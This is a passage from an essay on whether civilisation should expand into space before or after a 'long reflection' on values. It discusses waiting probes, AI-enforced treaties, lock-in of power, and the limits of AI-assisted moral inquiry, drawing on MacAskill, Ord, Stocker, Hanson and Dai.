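- Engineers keep copies of the system in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
- They reload the original system to check that later versions have not changed their goals.

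A waiting probe's constitution could be a single rule to hold the star and do nothing else until a valid message arrives. But its designers could instead order it to fill the galaxy with monuments to a dictator, and the four steps would preserve that order just as well. The method does not depend on whether the goal is good or carefully considered.

Expanding first therefore carries a risk whether or not the method is reliable. If it is unreliable, probes may drift from their purpose before the reflection is over. If it is reliable, a careful civilisation can expand early and still change course later, but any group that can launch a probe can also use the method to fix a star's future permanently. Groups that are already sure of their values have no reason to tell their probes to wait.

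Settlers might not escape the dilemma. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and probably of their own children. A civilisation could then produce settlers who would always accept its instructions. It could also produce settlers permanently devoted to one religion or ruler, who would have no wish to reconsider.

### Treaties and default rules

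Countries might avoid the worst outcome by agreeing that every probe must wait. MacAskill thinks two countries could use advanced AI to enforce a treaty indefinitely. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police systems were built to obey the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally. Under a treaty on probes, countries could inspect each probe in the same way before launch, to confirm that it would wait and would accept orders only from the agreed authority.

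The treaty would have to be in force before the first launch it was meant to control. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination over very large distances, so bad ground rules, or none at all, could lead to enormous waste. JordanStone would ban interstellar travel until there was a system of government that could spread ahead of the settlers or along with them. That government would have to be impossible to overthrow, know every way someone could destroy a galaxy or create astronomical suffering, and be able to see and stop any attempt.

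JordanStone compares such a system to God, suggests that it might have to be a superintelligent AI, and admits that it sounds very authoritarian. People would then have to decide how to govern the whole galaxy to keep other decisions open. MacAskill notes that treaties enforced by AI need not last indefinitely, and an expiring commitment could limit the damage from a mistake. But the expiry rule would have to remain intact aboard every ship, and somebody would need the authority to replace the treaty when it ended.

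Telling a probe to wait for a message still involves a decision about values, because the instruction has to include a default in case no message ever comes. The probe could leave the star alone forever, put it to the use that seemed best at launch, or try to work out the answer for itself. Even a one-in-a-million yearly risk of catastrophe would probably end the civilisation at home before it completed a million-year reflection, and the default would then matter more than the message.

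This is also a reason to launch some probes early, since they could preserve something of the civilisation if a catastrophe destroyed it at home. A probe that carried the civilisation's records, and perhaps the means to re-create people, might give those people another chance to reflect. Its senders would have to choose a default that allowed this, because if they told the probe to wait forever for a valid signature, the catastrophe could leave the star permanently unused.

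### Reversible claims in the solar system

Most of these problems are much smaller within the solar system. A radio signal takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so people can ask questions, change their instructions and get a reply within a day. They can also send inspectors to check a machine and replace it if it has gone wrong. Because the owners can examine an AI system every month, they don't have to build one that will stay faithful for a billion years.

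Sunlight is also easy to redirect. If a company uses this year's sunlight to run computers, a later owner can use next year's for something else. Metal from an asteroid can be made into a telescope and later recycled into part of a habitat. Both resources are convertible, but dismantling Mercury would be at best partly reversible. People could reuse its material, but they could not restore its geological record or recover what scientists might have learned from it.

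Having nearby resources would also help a civilisation expand quickly later. Sandberg compares two groups racing to a star 200 light years away. One starts with 80 per cent of the resources of a solar system, travels at 83 per cent of the speed of light, and arrives after 240 years. The other can travel at only 55 per cent of the speed of light and would take 361 years. But if it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can build a faster ship and arrive after 214 years. It arrives first if it gathers for at least 7 years and no more than about 40.

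In Sandberg's example, the slower group gains speed by burning up nearby star systems, which an undecided civilisation would want to avoid. Building an industry around the Sun could bring a similar gain, and would mostly use light that would otherwise escape into space. For a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, an increase in speed of only about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A civilisation that reflected while building up industry in the solar system might therefore lose little or no reach, as long as its rivals waited too.

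However, short distances do not settle who owns the resources. A country that controlled most of the Sun's output might refuse to share it after the reflection, even though its machines could easily serve other purposes. Expiring licences could help only while other countries were strong enough to enforce them. If they were not, the first allocation of sunlight might become as permanent as an allocation of stars.

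A claim in the solar system could also quickly become irreversible. A swarm of mirrors around the Sun might power a launch to every reachable galaxy within hours. Its owner could use an industry that other people might still have redirected to send out billions of probes beyond their control. Limiting the industry's size would not be enough to prevent this. Other countries would also need to inspect any launchers and be able to cut off their power, and they would have to set up these controls before the swarm was large enough to use.

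## Whether the reflection would take place under either order

Waiting probes, expiring licences and inspected launchers can keep a choice open, but somebody still has to think about the choice and make it. People who favour expanding first expect the owners of the resources to reflect afterwards, while those who favour reflecting first expect humanity to hold back until it has finished reflecting, and either group could be wrong.

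### Whether the winners would examine their values

Expansion could leave one ruler or a small group in control of nearly everything. In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power or reflect at length, so many futures would still be possible. But he thinks extensive reflection would become less likely. Moral progress often depends on open debate, where people have to justify their views to those who disagree. A dictator would not have to justify their views or even hear opposing arguments.

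In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill similarly said that good reflection tends to come from dealing with other people. Wiblin added that people who become wealthy or influential already stop getting the pushback that sharpens their ideas. MacAskill also expects the contest for power to favour the wrong people, and gives Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. These were individuals who controlled states, so they are weaker evidence about an elected government that reached the asteroids first. However, MacAskill thinks any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian. He would prefer a coalition of democracies to build superintelligent AI, because they are unlikely all to become authoritarian.

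Death has so far limited how long any ruler's values could last. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If the owners of the stars never died, this source of change would disappear. They might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could then choose to be certain of a doctrine regardless of the evidence, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to do the same with the moral opinions of their time.

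A group that starts with only temporary control could make it permanent. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can probably stay in power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure the next 40, a process he calls lock-in escape velocity. If each term is twice as long as the last and carries a 5 per cent chance of losing power, the leaders have a 42 per cent chance of staying in power for 17 terms, which cover over a million years. If every term lasted only 10 years and carried the same risk, they would almost certainly lose power within a thousand years. If the risk started at 5 per cent and halved with each term, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping power for ever.

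Owners who wanted to reflect might also lose ground to others who did not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this worry in a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, asking whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition with values that favour only growth, which he compares to locusts. If one group doubles its industry every year and a more thoughtful one grows by 90 per cent a year, the first will be nearly three times as large after 20 years. Defence dominance would protect what the slower group already held, but the faster one would still claim most of the unclaimed resources.

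Hanson opposes creating a world government to restrain such competition. In *The past and future of good and evil*, he argues that open inquiry can last only as part of a culture that also competes well, which he thinks means letting capitalism run most things. His remedy would protect inquiry only if the culture could keep up with its rivals while supporting it.

*Viatopia and Buy-In* is more hopeful. It argues that most people are satisficers, who stop wanting more once their main needs and desires are met. Advanced AI could create enough wealth to keep them more than satisfied while humanity reflected. The number of stars makes this plausible. If the Milky Way has 100 billion star systems, an agreement could give ten to each of ten billion people and leave every other galaxy undecided. That would commit only one of the about 20 billion galaxies within reach.

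People with ten stars each would have little personal reason to break the agreement. But contentment would not give them a reason to examine their values, and the winners of a race for the Sun would probably be harder to satisfy than most people. Someone already rich who still wanted to control the solar system might want more after getting it.

Owners who did reflect would also have to act on what they learned. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They treat the chance of reaching those conditions separately. If good conditions, accurate views and sufficient motivation each had a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about a third. If reflection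 had that chance of succeeding under both orders, the fixed share at which expanding first stops being better in the break-even model would rise from 2.67*L* to about 5.9*L*.

### Whether a safe pause could begin

In the 2020 blog essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that humanity could reach a safe pause only by making some of the decisions the pause was meant to examine. To remove the risk of nuclear war, for example, countries might have to accept a world government or let one power have all the nuclear weapons. MacAskill had suggested that people with enhanced intellects might do the reflecting, but whether to change human beings so deeply is itself a question for the reflection. A reflection of 10,000 years would also depend on some 500 generations making sacrifices for people they would never meet. Much longer lives might make those sacrifices easier to accept,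 but whether to extend lives that far is another question for the reflection.

Stocker also worries that the way humanity reached the pause would bias its conclusions. Aristotle may have defended slavery because his society depended on it. If humanity had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems to reach the pause, its philosophers might be slow to conclude that those systems had mattered.

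Stocker expects rivalry to end the pause early. A group might think it would gain more by being first to explore the galaxy than by waiting. If everyone knows this, they expect the pause to fail, which makes waiting even less attractive. He infers that only authoritarian institutions could maintain the pause. But his argument assumes that a group that broke the pause would probably succeed, and inspections could make success less likely.

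Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, doubts that controlling a few big decisions would be enough to prevent irreversible change. People's small choices tend to shift together, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts, and Hanson thinks that coordination would deserve the name "world government".

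He also fears that the pause might never end. People used to a static society devoted to discussing values might come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal. Stocker similarly asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

Ord thinks Hanson is attacking a straw man. In a reply to Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he says neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was complete. They would delay radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading humanity through the galaxy. People could take such a step once they were sure the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version.

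Ord's reply removes the need for a government that supervises ordinary life, but somebody would still have to stop everyone from building superintelligent AI for as long as the reflection lasted, perhaps for thousands of years. The gradual changes Hanson describes would also continue, and might alter people's values as much as any single decision. Ord accepts this because he sees the long reflection as continuing a messy process of moral improvement that has already lasted thousands of years. He would be cautious about giving it a formal structure, because that could make it more likely to get stuck.

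Another possible reply is to permit any change that people could reverse, even with great difficulty. Under this rule, countries could rewrite their constitutions, but nobody could launch a probe that would ignore later instructions. But with enough money and cooperation, people could undo almost anything short of extinction, so the rule would allow many changes that nobody would reverse in practice. A short list of forbidden steps, like Ord's, would be easier to apply.

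The pause could also start short, without a promise to wait thousands of years. *Why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's idea of "bootstrapping", in which the world agrees to delay major decisions and extends the delay whenever people find more they should consider. This partly answers Stocker, because countries could agree to a short delay without first creating a world government or extending human lives.

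The chance of extending the pause would depend heavily on the voting rule. Suppose ten blocs vote on each extension, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting it. An extension would pass only 35 per cent of the time if all ten had to agree, but 99 per cent of the time if seven were enough. Hanson fears that a small group could prolong the pause. Requiring seven votes would also prevent that, though a contented majority could still renew the pause for ever. Rulers could also reach lock-in escape velocity through repeated extensions, so other people would need the power to remove whoever ran the pause.

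Dai doubts that humanity can make itself safe before it reflects. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he argues that human flaws could send the reflection off course, or make people overconfident enough to end it too soon. He therefore expects humanity to be secure only once it has largely corrected those flaws. Ord would still deal with the most urgent dangers first, though he admits that nobody could remove every trap beforehand. He expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

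### Whether people would think well while they waited

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that a pause could make people worse at thinking. It considers a harsh version with little economic growth, which it acknowledges the idea's supporters may not have meant. War and commerce penalise groups that misunderstand the world. Without those penalties, ideas might spread because they were fun to believe or because believers punished dissent, whether or not they were true. If the economy did not grow, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and many would use moral arguments to claim a larger share. Japan largely closed itself to the world for over two centuries, and the essay's author knows of no great advance that resulted.

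The essay also questions a check that MacAskill proposed in *What We Owe the Future*. He suggested that migration would provide evidence about which societies are better, but also that international rules might stop any country from becoming too populous. Once the most attractive country was full, nobody else could show a preference for it by moving there.

The essay concludes that people should reflect while the economy grows and humanity settles other galaxies. Its argument supports growth much better than it supports settlement. People can trade, compete and try out new institutions within the solar system, while news of an experiment in the nearest large galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to arrive.

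A commenter on the essay adds that people often become dedicated altruists because they see urgent problems in the world. If humanity had dealt with most of these problems before the pause, people might form different values during it, and it is hard to know whether those values would be better.

The reflection might also have no single answer to find. Stocker, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, argues that classical and Christian ideals are both attractive but that nobody has reconciled them in two thousand years. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects complete agreement, but less so for Ord, who would accept a compromise, because people could still learn which of their disagreements rest on mistakes and what each side would have to give up.

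### When the holders would misuse the option

Others share Gloor's objection that option value exists mainly where careful people are already in charge, and *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of it. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that people would need good and fairly unselfish values to give up settling space for moral reasons, and that people like that would probably have settled it fairly well anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malevolent agents, who would make worse decisions than people could make today.

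The following figures are invented, but they show how this works.

| Who controls the future | Probability | Value without a later choice | Value with a later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful people | 60% | 70 | 90 |
| Indifferent people | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| Malevolent people | 10% | −100 | −100 |

The later choice raises the average value from 35 to 47, and all of the gain comes from the future that was already the best. Putting careful people in charge instead of malevolent ones would raise the average by another 19, even though malevolent people had only a 10 per cent chance of control.

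Option value still matters to some degree. Gloor notes that even a world that had reflected carefully might have some risk of vast suffering to reduce, and that its people might discover considerations that change which risks matter most. But reflection alone does not guarantee a good result. A commenter on the essay points out that people could reflect and still accept enormous suffering for the sake of other goods, or endorse severe retribution.

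Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the essay also quotes, warns that if people settle space before reflecting together, the distances between settlements could make it much harder to coordinate on preventing suffering, or on anything else. If a hundred independent groups each had a 90 per cent chance of being careful, about ten would probably misuse their resources. If one government with the same chance controlled everything, there would be a 10 per cent chance that it misused all the resources. The expected share misused is the same, so the choice depends partly on whether having a few terrible regions is better or worse than a small risk that the whole universe is terrible.

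### How long reflection must last

Ord now says that the reflection should ideally last thousands of years, and at most millions, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable share of the future. Aldred (2024) reports in *Long Reflection Reading List* that people in unpublished discussions had begun to take seriously a reflection lasting only weeks, in which many very fast AI systems would do most of the thinking.

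A calculation by Stocker makes this conceivable. All the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental operations. A computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² per second, enough to repeat all of human thought in a millionth of a second. At Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second for one brain, ten billion people thinking for 10,000 years would perform about 3 × 10³⁸ operations, which the computer could do in less than a thousandth of a second.

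Stocker doubts that this would solve the problem. People would have to build the computer first, and might make irreversible mistakes before they finished it. The calculation also depends on philosophy being a computation that more or faster minds could finish sooner. He thinks this is probably true of pure mathematics but may not be true of philosophy, because great thinkers draw on the circumstances in which they live. Some evidence also takes time to collect, whatever computers can do. For example, it takes about 20 years to find out how children raised in a new kind of society turn out as adults.

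### What AI can contribute to moral inquiry

AI already helps with some parts of philosophy. MacAskill told Wiblin that ChatGPT Pro had been enormously useful in formal analytic philosophy and had let him work out mathematical parts of a theory that were beyond his training. The theory, which he calls the saturation view, holds that variety is valuable in itself and that each further copy of the same kind of life adds less. This matters for how to use galaxies, because it implies that the best future would contain many different kinds of lives rather than copies of the best one. He thinks the view's main drawback is that it also limits how much additional suffering of an existing kind can matter, however many beings suffer.

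Mathematicians can check whether this limit follows from the theory, but they have no similar way to check whether it is acceptable or a reason to reject the theory. MacAskill's account is one philosopher's testimony and mostly concerns work that others can check, so it provides little evidence that AI can settle moral questions that have no checkable answer.

Dai lists human flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with AI assistance. People are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to improve at it. Flattery or a plausible argument can also easily mislead them. They might therefore be unable to tell whether an AI's moral argument was sound or only persuasive. Dai's main reason for hope is that humans have somehow made progress over a very long time and might continue if nobody gains the power to stop them.

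The companies that train AI systems could also influence what people conclude. MacAskill says a handful of people at these companies shape how AI responds when millions of users ask about ethics or politics. He wants AI to help people reflect and consider others without promoting a particular moral view. A commenter on Dai's essay worries that if society left much of its thinking to AI, a few very similar systems would dominate, and there would be less reliance on the many people who now correct one another because they have different blind spots.

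Ord imagined the long reflection taking place before anyone built superintelligent AI, with the help of narrower and safer tools such as theorem provers. But a reflection lasting only weeks would probably need superintelligent AI. People may therefore have to choose between reflecting slowly before they build it and reflecting quickly after taking that irreversible step.

### How a short reflection weakens the case for haste

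If people could reflect well in a short time, they would gain much less by expanding first. The earlier example assumed an agreement with a 1 per cent yearly chance of breaking down. In that example, expanding first was better than reflecting for a century if less than about 85 per cent of the resources became fixed. That limit falls to about 1.3 per cent for one year of reflection and about 0.1 per cent for one month.

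The quality of the reflection then matters more than the resources saved by hurrying. Even if no resources became fixed, expanding first would be worse than starting with a one-year reflection that had a 90 per cent chance of success if it reduced that chance below about 88.7 per cent. A reflection could also be too short. Cutting it from a century to a year would save about 31 per cent of the resources in this example, but would not be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of success from 90 per cent to less than about 10 per cent.

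A short reflection would also make it safer to send out waiting probes early. If people launched probes a year before they finished reflecting, a radio message with their conclusions would reach each destination no more than a year after the probe did, so the probes would have little time to build anything that people could not change. The greater danger would be on Earth, where the group that controlled the launch sites and the AI systems could use that year to secure its power for the next ten years.
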